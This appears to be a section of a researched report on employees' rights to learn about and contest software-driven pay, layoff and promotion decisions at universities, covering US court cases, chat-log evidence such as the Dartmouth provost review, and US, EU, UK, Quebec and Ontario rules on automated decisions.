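Diligent, which sells software to boards, advertises an "AI Board Member" that reads board packets, minutes and past decisions and adds public filings and peer benchmarks. Neither the law on reliance nor the tax rules make such a product a trustee. If it supplies the peer group for a president's salary, the committee has to examine that group as carefully as it would a consultant's. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that a venture capital firm gave an algorithm a board seat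 and a vote in 2014, but that in practice the human directors used it to analyze data quickly.

Private use of a chatbot is a further risk in exit negotiations, because a trustee who pastes the university lawyer's advice into a personal account might lose the right to keep it from the president whose severance the board is negotiating. Fortune's *Most boards have no AI policy. Directors use it anyway*, an article sponsored by a board-software vendor, reports that a federal judge ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not cover strategy papers someone had written with a consumer chatbot. The danger is real, though the vendor has an interest in warning trustees away from free tools.

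## What can an employee find out, and how can the decision be challenged?

An employee who suspects that software got a raise or layoff decision wrong needs to know which data it used and how it produced its result. In the United States, the right to find out depends mainly on whether the university is public and on what the employee's contract guarantees. European law gives everyone a right to an explanation, mostly for decisions that software makes more or less on its own.

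### Three reasons why a score can be hard to check

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity. An organization may keep its method secret, or the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to follow it. A machine-learning model may also be hard to explain because of how it works and its scale, even when an expert can inspect all of it.

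The remedy for secrecy is to disclose the method, either to the employee or to an independent expert who promises to keep it confidential. Disclosure alone does little for someone who lacks technical knowledge. A laboratory technician who has never heard of a compa-ratio would learn more from a plain explanation, or from a union's statistician, than from the code of a merit matrix.

Neither remedy works well for a model that contains billions of numbers, because reading them doesn't reveal a reason for the result. An investigator can still test such a model by changing one input at a time. A university can also avoid the problem by using a simpler method for any decision it may have to justify.

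Institutions sometimes offer the wrong remedy. A workshop on statistics, for example, won't help employees ranked last by a formula that the vendor refuses to reveal.

### The Houston teachers' secret scores

The best-known American ruling on secret scores in employment is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. It concerns schoolteachers whose scores came from a statistical model, not a chatbot. According to the opinion, the city's public school system began rating teachers partly on their students' test results in the 2011–12 school year.

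The software company SAS calculated a "value-added" score for each teacher whose subject had enough test data. In general, the score compared the progress of the teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS then divided it by its standard error, a measure of how far the score might be off by chance:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and anything below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. An expert for the teachers pointed out that scores of −1.99 and −2.01 led to different ratings although there is no meaningful difference between them. Student performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the following year.

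In 2012, the school district made low value-added growth a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The district reported that 20.3% of ineffective teachers left in the first year it counted, 24.4% in the second and 25% in the third.

The district said it had not dismissed anyone solely because of a low score, but the court found that the record indicated otherwise. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of their scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took other posts before any termination hearing. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers after citing their performance and their students' lack of progress in proposals to dismiss them or not renew their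 contracts. Many teachers therefore left, some with severance, without anyone testing their scores.

Teachers could not have tested their scores, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the school district, which did not audit the scores. Teachers received only a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

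Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying SAS to reanalyze the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. Nebraska's z-scores had the same weakness, because each one also depended on other people's data.

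### Which claims survived

The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). They asked for an order against using the scores in dismissals, not for money. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the school district's request to end the case without a trial:

| Claim | The teachers' argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | Nobody facing dismissal could check whether the score was correct | Survived |
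| Substantive due process, irrationality | The scores did not reliably identify effective teachers | Failed, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" |
| Substantive due process, vagueness | Teachers could not tell how to earn a better rating | Failed, because they knew that low scores could lead to dismissal |
| Equal protection | The district wrongly classified teachers by their scores and pressed supervisors to bring classroom ratings into line | Failed, because matching the ratings did not classify anyone and the scoring system was rational enough |

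Procedural due process requires the government to use a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. Substantive due process concerns the rule itself, but judges strike down a rule like Houston's only if it has no rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

On the surviving claim, Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. Smith thought the teachers' position was stronger in one respect, because another laboratory can confirm a drug test if it has the sample, but nobody outside SAS could confirm a teacher's score.

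The school district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to give away its trade secrets. Smith agreed but held that the right remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A public employer may therefore be unable to dismiss people based on a formula that its vendor keeps secret.

The district also argued that a hearing officer could ignore the score. Smith wrote that this "beggars belief", given the district's official goal of removing teachers with low scores. The same objection would apply to a public university that promises independent human review but judges its deans on how many low scorers they remove.

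The ruling protects an employee's chance to check the calculation, but it doesn't ensure that the score is a good measure of teaching, even if the school calculates it correctly and teachers can reproduce it.

The parties settled before trial, as the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union, announced in *Federal Suit Settlement*. The school district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss any teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel with faculty members to advise on appraisals. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and other courts don't have to follow it.

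### Who could use the same argument at a public university

Due process protects a public employee's job only if the employee has a "property interest" in it, meaning a legal entitlement to keep it. Tenured professors have one, and so do staff whom the university can dismiss only for good cause. People on fixed-term contracts usually have one until the contract ends.

The Supreme Court made this distinction in two college cases in 1972. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, an assistant professor with a one-year contract at a Wisconsin state university had no property interest in a second year. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, a Texas college teacher without formal tenure could try to prove that the college's practices had in effect given him tenure.

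If a public university dismissed a tenured professor over a vendor's secret productivity score, the professor would have a good argument based on Houston. Under the standards that Smith applied, which also appear in *Levitt v. University of Texas at El Paso* (1985), the university must explain the cause in enough detail for the employee to show any error, identify the witnesses and their testimony, and offer a timely hearing before people with academic expertise who appear impartial.

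Layoffs for financial reasons require less. In *Johnson v. Board of Regents* (1974), a federal court held that tenured professors whom Wisconsin's state universities had laid off to save money were entitled to written reasons, a description of how their university had chosen them, the data it had relied on and a chance to respond. The professors lost because the universities had done enough. The decision is old and comes from a trial court, but it supports the Nebraska professors' view that they should have seen more than their own departments' results. It doesn't settle whether a university must release a whole dataset so that one person can check their score.

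Pay decisions are harder to challenge on due process grounds. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that a Tennessee court had found no protected property interest in teachers' performance bonuses. A discretionary merit raise is probably not protected either, but salary or severance guaranteed by contract has a stronger claim to protection. Someone left off a succession plan has lost only a chance at promotion, which is seldom a protected interest.

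Resigning doesn't necessarily end a due process claim. Smith cited an earlier decision holding that an employee who has to choose between resigning and being terminated can still bring the claim. But an employee who accepts severance usually signs a release giving up most legal claims, so it makes sense to ask for the score and the data before signing.

Employees of public universities can also request information under open-records laws, but these requests can fail when the vendor controls the information. The Houston union repeatedly requested the scoring information under Texas law. The district refused because the material was proprietary and the district did not hold it.

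### Private universities

The Constitution's due process clauses restrain only government, so employees of private universities must rely on contracts and statutes. A faculty handbook may promise written reasons, access to a file or a hearing before colleagues, and courts in many states treat such promises as binding. If the handbook lets a committee examine the grounds for a dismissal, the university may breach that promise by relying on a score the committee can't examine. An administrator without a contract or a handbook promise may have no right to reasons.

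A union can demand information it needs to handle a grievance, but not always in the form it wants. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a power company had used an aptitude test to reject senior workers who applied for better jobs. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to give the union the test itself, or individual scores without the workers' consent. The company had been willing to show the material to a psychologist chosen by the union, and a similar arrangement could let a statistician examine a vendor's pay model. But federal labor law does not cover many tenured professors at private universities, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Yeshiva University's faculty were managers.

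Federal age discrimination law gives some laid-off employees in both sectors a right to information. If a university runs a group layoff and asks people aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims in return for severance, it must tell them the job titles and ages of those it selected and the ages of comparable colleagues it kept. It must also give the people it asks at least 45 days to consider the offer.

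Suppose the list shows that a department had 12 people, five of them over 55, and that all four people laid off were over 55. There are 495 ways to choose four people from 12, and in five of them all four are over 55. If the four had been chosen at random, the chance of this result would be 5 ÷ 495, or about 1%. An employee can spot a pattern like this in the list, but the list doesn't include anyone's score, and courts disagree about whether the employer must also disclose its selection criteria.

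An employee who files a discrimination suit gets broader access to evidence, because the court can order the university to produce it. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a tenure dispute, the Supreme Court refused to give universities a special privilege to withhold confidential peer reviews. A software ranking should arguably get no more protection than a professor's confidential letter about a colleague, though a judge might limit who can see a vendor's trade secrets.

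### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to both public and private universities. Article 15 lets employees obtain a copy of their personal data, whether or not a computer made the decision. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

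Article 22 generally bans decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. A dismissal clearly has a legal effect, but a slightly smaller raise might not be significant enough for the ban to apply.

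Most universities would answer that a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions.

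The court rejected this argument, as the National Law Review explains, and held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court also wanted to close a gap in protection, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say that it had not refused anyone a loan.

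Under the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor's ranking of a European university's staff for layoffs could itself count as an automated decision if managers nearly always follow it. But no court is known to have applied the ruling to a university's pay or layoffs, and it is open to argument how closely managers must follow a ranking before they "draw strongly" on it, as the ruling requires.

### What counts as a human decision

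On April 4, 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement in a case much closer to dismissal. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and maintained that employees had reviewed the software's fraud signals. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers before closing their accounts.

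In a companion ruling, the court ordered Uber to explain some of its other automated decisions, including how it assigned rides and set fares. Uber failed to comply with the ruling on closed accounts, and in October 2023 another Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The Amsterdam judges expected the company to prove that the review was real, which is reasonable because an employee can't know what happened during the review. A university in the same position would need evidence beyond a signature that its reviewers had the authority and information to disagree, and that they sometimes did.

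The rule gives an employee fuller rights under Articles 15 and 22 when the human review is a sham than when a conscientious dean considers the software's advice and is misled by it. The experiments on reviewers suggest that deans may often be misled in this way. In that case, the employee can still obtain the underlying personal data and challenge the decision under national employment law, but can't count on an explanation of the software's logic.

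### How much explanation is enough

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled some of what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as inadequate. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

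The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and equations alone would not satisfy its duty to explain the decision. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

A university might explain a layoff score by writing, "Your score was 62 and the cutoff was 65. The system recorded four years of service. With nine, your score would have been 67." An employee who had worked there for nine years would see the error and could prove it with an appointment letter.

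If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). This is a practical way around secrecy, though a judge may need an expert to understand the formula.

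The European and Houston approaches would catch different mistakes. The European approach covers far more people, and its explanation should expose false personal data or an irrelevant factor. It might not expose a programming error that miscalculates everybody's score, because the company describes the method without letting employees rerun it. Houston's standard would let employees test the calculation, but only government employees with a protected interest in their jobs.

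### Britain and Quebec

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally allow an organization to make significant automated decisions about people if it tells them about the decision, lets them comment on it, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity and trade union membership. A British university would be much less free to automate layoffs if its software used medical records than if it used only job titles and years of service. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organizations to consider how far profiling produced the result. This should make it harder for a university to avoid the rules by having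 someone simply sign off on the software's decision, though much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

Quebec's law on access to public bodies' documents covers the province's universities, including McGill. Since September 2023, a public body that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing of personal information must tell the person that it has done so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the information it used, the reasons for the decision and the main factors and parameters behind it. The person can ask the body to correct errors in the data and can present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

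Quebec's list is more specific than the European phrase "meaningful information", and the automatic notice helps people who would never have suspected that software was involved. But the rule covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. If Quebec's courts read that word literally, a university could avoid the rule by having a dean approve each result. The courts might instead look at who really decided, as the Amsterdam judges did.

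### Chat logs as evidence

When an administrator uses a chatbot, the conversation log may be the best evidence of whether it influenced the decision. Suppose a dean types, "Write a letter explaining why this professor should get no raise," and uploads the professor's file ten minutes later. The log would suggest that the dean had decided before consulting the model, and perhaps before reading the file. If the dean instead asked for a neutral summary and changed his view after reading it, the log would be evidence that the summary influenced him.

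Such records have already surfaced in disputes over other decisions. Depositions about canceled federal humanities grants revealed the ChatGPT prompt an official used to flag projects. He called this an "intermediary step", while Techdirt argued that he had asked ChatGPT to justify a decision he had already made. A prompt's date and exact wording can help settle such disagreements.

At public universities, people may also be able to see the logs without a lawsuit. The University of Colorado's *Using AI meeting tools?* tells staff that a ChatGPT conversation may be a public record if it documents university business. It advises them not to use AI summaries for sensitive or confidential meetings, and to keep transcripts and summaries only as long as retention rules require. Open-records laws often exempt personnel files, so an employee might get a log about their own raise when a journalist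 could not.

The University of Nebraska warns its staff that AI conversations are "legally discoverable", meaning an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them, including those in personal accounts used for university work. It tells employees not to enter personnel details or discuss legal matters or internal investigations. It also advises them to delete any chat they wouldn't want seen in the long term as soon as the task is finished, so that it is permanently removed after 30 days.

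Deleting chats can protect a colleague whose health or salary was discussed, because a stored conversation can leak and the colleague may not want it kept. But a dismissed employee may need a conversation that an administrator would rather keep private. If someone ignored Nebraska's ban and pasted in a list of people to lay off, following the deletion advice would also destroy the evidence that they had broken the rule.

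Federal regulations require universities to keep personnel records, including those about pay and layoffs, for at least two years. If an employee files a discrimination charge, the university must keep the relevant records until the case ends. A university that expects a lawsuit must also preserve evidence, and a court can penalize it for losing electronic records it should have kept. It isn't settled whether every chatbot conversation about an employee counts as a personnel record, but deleting one after 30 days would be risky if it influenced a layoff.

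A workable rule would let staff delete chats used only for routine drafting, such as correcting the grammar in a meeting notice. If a chat contributed to someone's raise, layoff or place in a succession plan, staff would save the prompts and answers in the decision file. The university would suspend automatic deletion whenever a dispute looked likely.

Some AI services offer zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. This protects privacy but can leave nothing to examine later. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 3 memo in which the Justice Department asks federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of its AI use. The memo names zero data retention as an example, but it creates no new legal duties and doesn't require companies to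 keep records in any particular way.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that federal agencies which create no records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". A provost's office could insulate its decisions in the same way.

### What Dartmouth's logs revealed

An investigation at Dartmouth College showed how much a university can learn from an administrator's AI account, although it concerned published writing, not personnel decisions. On September 25, 2026, President Sian Leah Beilock appointed a five-member committee to review how Provost Santiago Schnell had used AI in his articles. The committee compared publishers' rules with Schnell's messages and the logs of his college account for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It did not use detection software.

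Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) quotes prompts about a chemistry paper. Schnell had asked Claude to act as a reviewer, correct the manuscript files and revise a figure. He also asked Claude to check a response from ChatGPT, so his use of a second service was visible in the log. When he disclosed his use of AI to the journal on October 6, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude. Without the college's logs, the committee might never have noticed the omission.

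The committee found that Schnell had broken at least two publications' rules and had not been forthcoming. One was The Washington Post, which had published his column about AI cheating. He had said he used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" in the column, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

The logs also left large gaps. Schnell let the committee inspect his college laptop but did not provide logs from the personal AI accounts he used for his writing, and he did not meet with the committee. He had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025, and the committee examined only some of them in the month it had. It acknowledged that information he withheld might have affected its findings. Logs also cannot show how carefully someone read an answer, or which ideas they had before typing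 the prompt.

The committee was not a disciplinary body and recommended no punishment. Beilock announced Schnell's resignation on October 28 in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) and said the decision was his own. Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) reports that the faculty had been due to hold a no-confidence vote on him less than two weeks later.

Whether a log exists can depend on which program an administrator uses. Dartmouth also runs a separate service, Dartmouth Chat, for which its technology office keeps no logs of prompts beyond what the software needs to maintain a session. A review of someone who had used only that service might have had far fewer records to examine.

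Administrators' personal AI accounts are a bigger obstacle for an employee who challenges a raise or a layoff. More than half of respondents to EDUCAUSE's survey had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide. A court can order an administrator to hand over relevant conversations from a private account, but a university grievance panel usually has to ask for them. Schnell's case shows that even a provost under investigation may not comply.

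## What do current laws require before and during use?

As of December 2026, Illinois and California regulate AI or automated systems in employment decisions at public and private universities. Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has postponed its rules for such systems until December 2027. The American rules mostly prohibit discriminatory results or require employers to tell people about the software, and they seldom require a university to test it before use.

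### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, renewal of employment, selection for training, discharge, discipline, tenure, or the terms and conditions of employment. Pay is a term of employment, and selection for training could include preparing favored candidates under a succession plan.

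"Tenure" has also long meant holding a job in employment law, so the legislators may not have been thinking of professors. Academic tenure still fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and a tenure decision usually also involves promotion or renewal.

The ban covers discriminatory effects, so Illinois staff can bring disparate impact claims to the state's Department of Human Rights while the EEOC is closing its own disparate impact complaints. They have two years to file a charge with the department and can later take the case to court.

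An employer also breaks the law if it uses AI for any of these purposes without notifying its employees, even if its results are fair to everyone. The act leaves the timing and form of the notice to the department's rules. It doesn't require an audit, an explanation of anyone's score or a human review, but it prohibits using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A departure-risk model that used home ZIP codes to estimate commuting time might violate this rule, since neighborhoods often differ in racial makeup.

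The act covers the state and its agencies, as well as any private employer with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year. Public and private nonprofit universities therefore have the same duties, with two exceptions. Religious educational institutions are exempt when they employ people of a particular religion to carry on their activities. The act also doesn't protect the "principal administrative officers" of governmental units. This may exclude the president of a public university but not of a private one.

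Illinois law counts a system as AI only if it infers from its input how to produce an output. A language model does this, and so does a departure-risk model trained on past resignations. A severance formula doesn't, and a weighted score probably doesn't either if a committee chose the weights.

### California's civil rights rules

California's Civil Rights Council uses a broader definition in its regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations apply the state's employment discrimination law to any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. This can include ordinary statistics and simple algorithms. Spreadsheets and calculators are exempt only if they don't make the decision themselves, so a merit matrix that automatically sets raises would be covered even though few people would call it AI.

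California's rules cover pay, promotion and dismissal at employers with five or more staff. They apply to the University of California, California State University and private nonprofit universities, except some religious ones. Employees can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or sue.

California doesn't require employers to test their systems for bias or to announce that they use them. But a court can consider whether an employer tested a system, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. A university that never tested its layoff software would therefore have less evidence to defend itself with.

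The firmest duty is to keep records. Employers must keep selection criteria and automated-decision data for four years after the record was created or the personnel action was taken, whichever is later. The data include the system's inputs and outputs and anything used to customize it for that employer. An administrator who deleted a chat that had influenced a raise, as routine privacy advice might suggest, could therefore put a California university in breach.

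The rule covers data, though, and doesn't clearly require employers to keep the software. A university might have every input and still be unable to reproduce a ranking because the vendor has retired the version of the model that produced it.

### Two California measures with large gaps

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions look stricter. They cover pay, promotion and termination, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must explain the system before using it, then offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

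But the underlying privacy law generally defines a business as a for-profit company, so it doesn't cover public or private nonprofit universities, however large. It covers a for-profit university that meets one of three tests, such as annual revenue above about $28 million. The state's privacy agency and its attorney general enforce the rules.

Even a covered business can avoid these rules by involving a person in the decision, because they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a tool falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

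The second measure, a 2023 statute, requires California's Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including employment decisions. The inventory must describe the data each system uses, the steps taken to reduce its risks, and whether people can contest its decisions.

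The statute expressly includes California State University and excludes the University of California. It also does not cover private universities. It creates a public record but gives employees no right to stop or correct anything. In 2025, the department reported that no agency had a high-risk system in use, which is hard to believe because the state prison system used software to score people's risk of reoffending. Because agencies classify their own systems, the inventory will omit those they regard as merely helpful.

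### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete impact assessments, which document a system's risks to the people it affects. Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Braidwood's *Colorado’s AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new act "a narrower transparency regime".

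The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. When software materially influences a decision about someone's employment, the employer must:

- give notice beforehand, which can be a prominent public posting
- describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days if the outcome is adverse
- on request, explain how to correct false data and offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable"
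- keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years.

The vendor must tell the employer about the software's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Neither the vendor nor the employer has to assess the software for bias before it is used. The replacement law dropped that duty, which would have done the most to catch a faulty ranking before anyone lost a job.

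Under the act's definition, meaningful human review requires more than a signature. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the result, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. They must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The definition doesn't mention time for the review.

The act clearly covers pay, because it refers repeatedly to compensation. Its definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that terminate an opportunity. Whether it covers promotion is less certain, because the act covers employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and an internal promotion changes a relationship that already exists. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips reads the state's proposed rules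 as covering hiring, promotion, pay and discipline.

### Which Colorado universities and tools are covered?

The act covers private nonprofit universities, since it has no exemption for nonprofits or small organizations. It doesn't mention public universities. It applies to any "person doing business in Colorado" and takes its definition of an employer from the state's wage law, which doesn't apply to the state or its agencies. A public university could use that definition to argue that the legislature excluded it.

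The opposing argument is that the act also regulates essential government services, which would make little sense if public bodies were exempt. In *SB 26-189*, an official estimate of the bill's costs, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) assumed that state agencies would have to comply. Neither the act nor the estimate settles the question, but a public university would be wise to prepare to comply.

Many simple tools are exempt, including calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A program that applies a severance formula is probably exempt too, although the act does not name such programs. General chatbots are exempt only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. A dean who uses one to choose between two employees could lose that exemption.

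The most questionable exemption is for tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader, and many provosts use AI this way. The act applies if the tool adds a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the decision. It probably doesn't apply if the tool only writes a summary, even if that summary leaves out a professor's best work.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, an organization normally gets 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Employees can't sue under the act but keep their claims under discrimination law. The act voids contract terms that would make a vendor or employer pay for discrimination the other caused, with an exception for vendors whose customers misuse the product.

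Enforcement may not begin on time. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act. On April 27, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce that act, or any law amending it, until he has finished the rules and the court has ruled. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

### New York and Connecticut

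New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), signed in December 2024 and amended in 2025, requires state agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions. The state's technology office keeps an inventory of the agencies' AI systems. The law also preserves employees' existing rights under union contracts.

The LOADinG Act doesn't cover private universities. It is less clear whether the State University of New York and the City University of New York count as state agencies, because some New York statutes include public universities among state agencies, while others list them separately or leave them out.

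According to Mills, Connecticut has required employers since October 1, 2026, to disclose in their WARN Act notices whether layoffs involved AI. The WARN Act, a federal law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs, covers private nonprofit universities but generally not state agencies. "Involved" could mean that AI replaced the work or that it helped choose whom to lay off, and a laid-off employee would need to know which.

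### Federal attempts to override state law

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to bring court challenges against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name in the order. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override many state AI laws.

Universities still have to comply with these state laws because an executive order can't repeal them and Congress has not passed a law that overrides them. Under the order, the proposed federal law would not override state rules on governments' own purchase and use of AI. If Congress followed that plan, inventories like California's could remain while duties on private employers ended. Older discrimination laws that apply to every kind of decision would be harder to override than a statute written about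 AI.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended use is to make decisions about promotion, termination or the terms of a working relationship, or to monitor and evaluate workers. The Act does not list pay separately, but pay is one of those terms. Lawmakers reasoned that such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, repeat old patterns of discrimination against women, older workers and others, and intrude on privacy.

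The act covers public and private universities. Before using a high-risk system, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. During use, it must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- follow the provider's instructions and watch for risks
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
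- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

Providers have heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and accuracy testing before they sell the system. Public universities must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. Private organizations that provide public services must do the same, and the act's preamble gives education as an example of such a service, so private universities would often have this duty too.

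National authorities will enforce the act. They can fine a company that neglects these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies. The high-risk rules for employment systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. Some parts of the act already apply, including a rule that since February 2025 generally bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions.

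The EU system would examine a layoff tool earlier than any of the American state laws described here. Its weakness is that a university could keep the logs for only six months and have none left when a dispute reached court, whereas California requires four years. The act's definition of AI also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, such as a merit matrix.

### Ontario

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in November 2024. It covers institutions under the province's public-sector privacy law, including publicly funded universities, but generally not private universities without public funding.

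The act would require public bodies selected by the government to tell the public about their use of AI, set up an accountability framework, manage the risks and, where regulations require it, have a person oversee the system. It doesn't single out pay, dismissal or promotion, but its general wording could cover them. Much depends on regulations that define who must do what. The province brought other parts of the act into force in January 2025 but not the AI provisions, and there is no public indication that those have taken effect since.

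Since July 2025, the province's privacy law has required public institutions to assess privacy risks before they collect personal information, but it excludes most employment records. A separate rule, in force since January 2026, requires employers with at least 25 staff to state in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants. No equivalent rule applies to layoffs or raises.

### The objection about cost

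Business groups say that rules like Colorado's cost too much and leave too little time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of businesses' compliance costs. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

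The complaint about timing is reasonable because the state held its hearing on the draft rules on October 26, about two months before the act takes effect. Armstrong and Vivek estimate the state's own cost at $56,286, mostly for writing the rules, but that figure can't be used to estimate a small college's expenses. A college with 200 employees may need nearly the same notices, training and record system as a university with 20,000.

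Some of the costs would be lower for universities than for the companies the Chamber represents. The Chamber objects that employers would have to name every source of personal data, including data brokers and upstream sources. A university's list would be short because a layoff ranking normally uses its own ratings and attendance records. A university can also avoid most of the duties by using a plain spreadsheet and having people analyze it. That would be an improvement if the spreadsheet is easier to check, but the university could still choose unfair weights.

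### Calling a tool merely advisory

A more serious objection is that employers can escape these laws by describing the software as advice. New York City's experience supports this objection. Since 2023, the city has required an annual bias audit of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers could also decide that a tool didn't assist substantially enough to count, and outsiders could not check those decisions.

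Laws differ in whether they cover tools that only advise. Illinois's law applies however little a tool influences the decision, and California's civil rights rules cover systems that only help a person decide. California's privacy rules are the easiest to avoid because they don't apply when human involvement is genuine. The EU exempts some narrow or preparatory tools that don't materially influence a decision, but it never exempts tools that profile people, and profiling includes predicting how well employees will perform.

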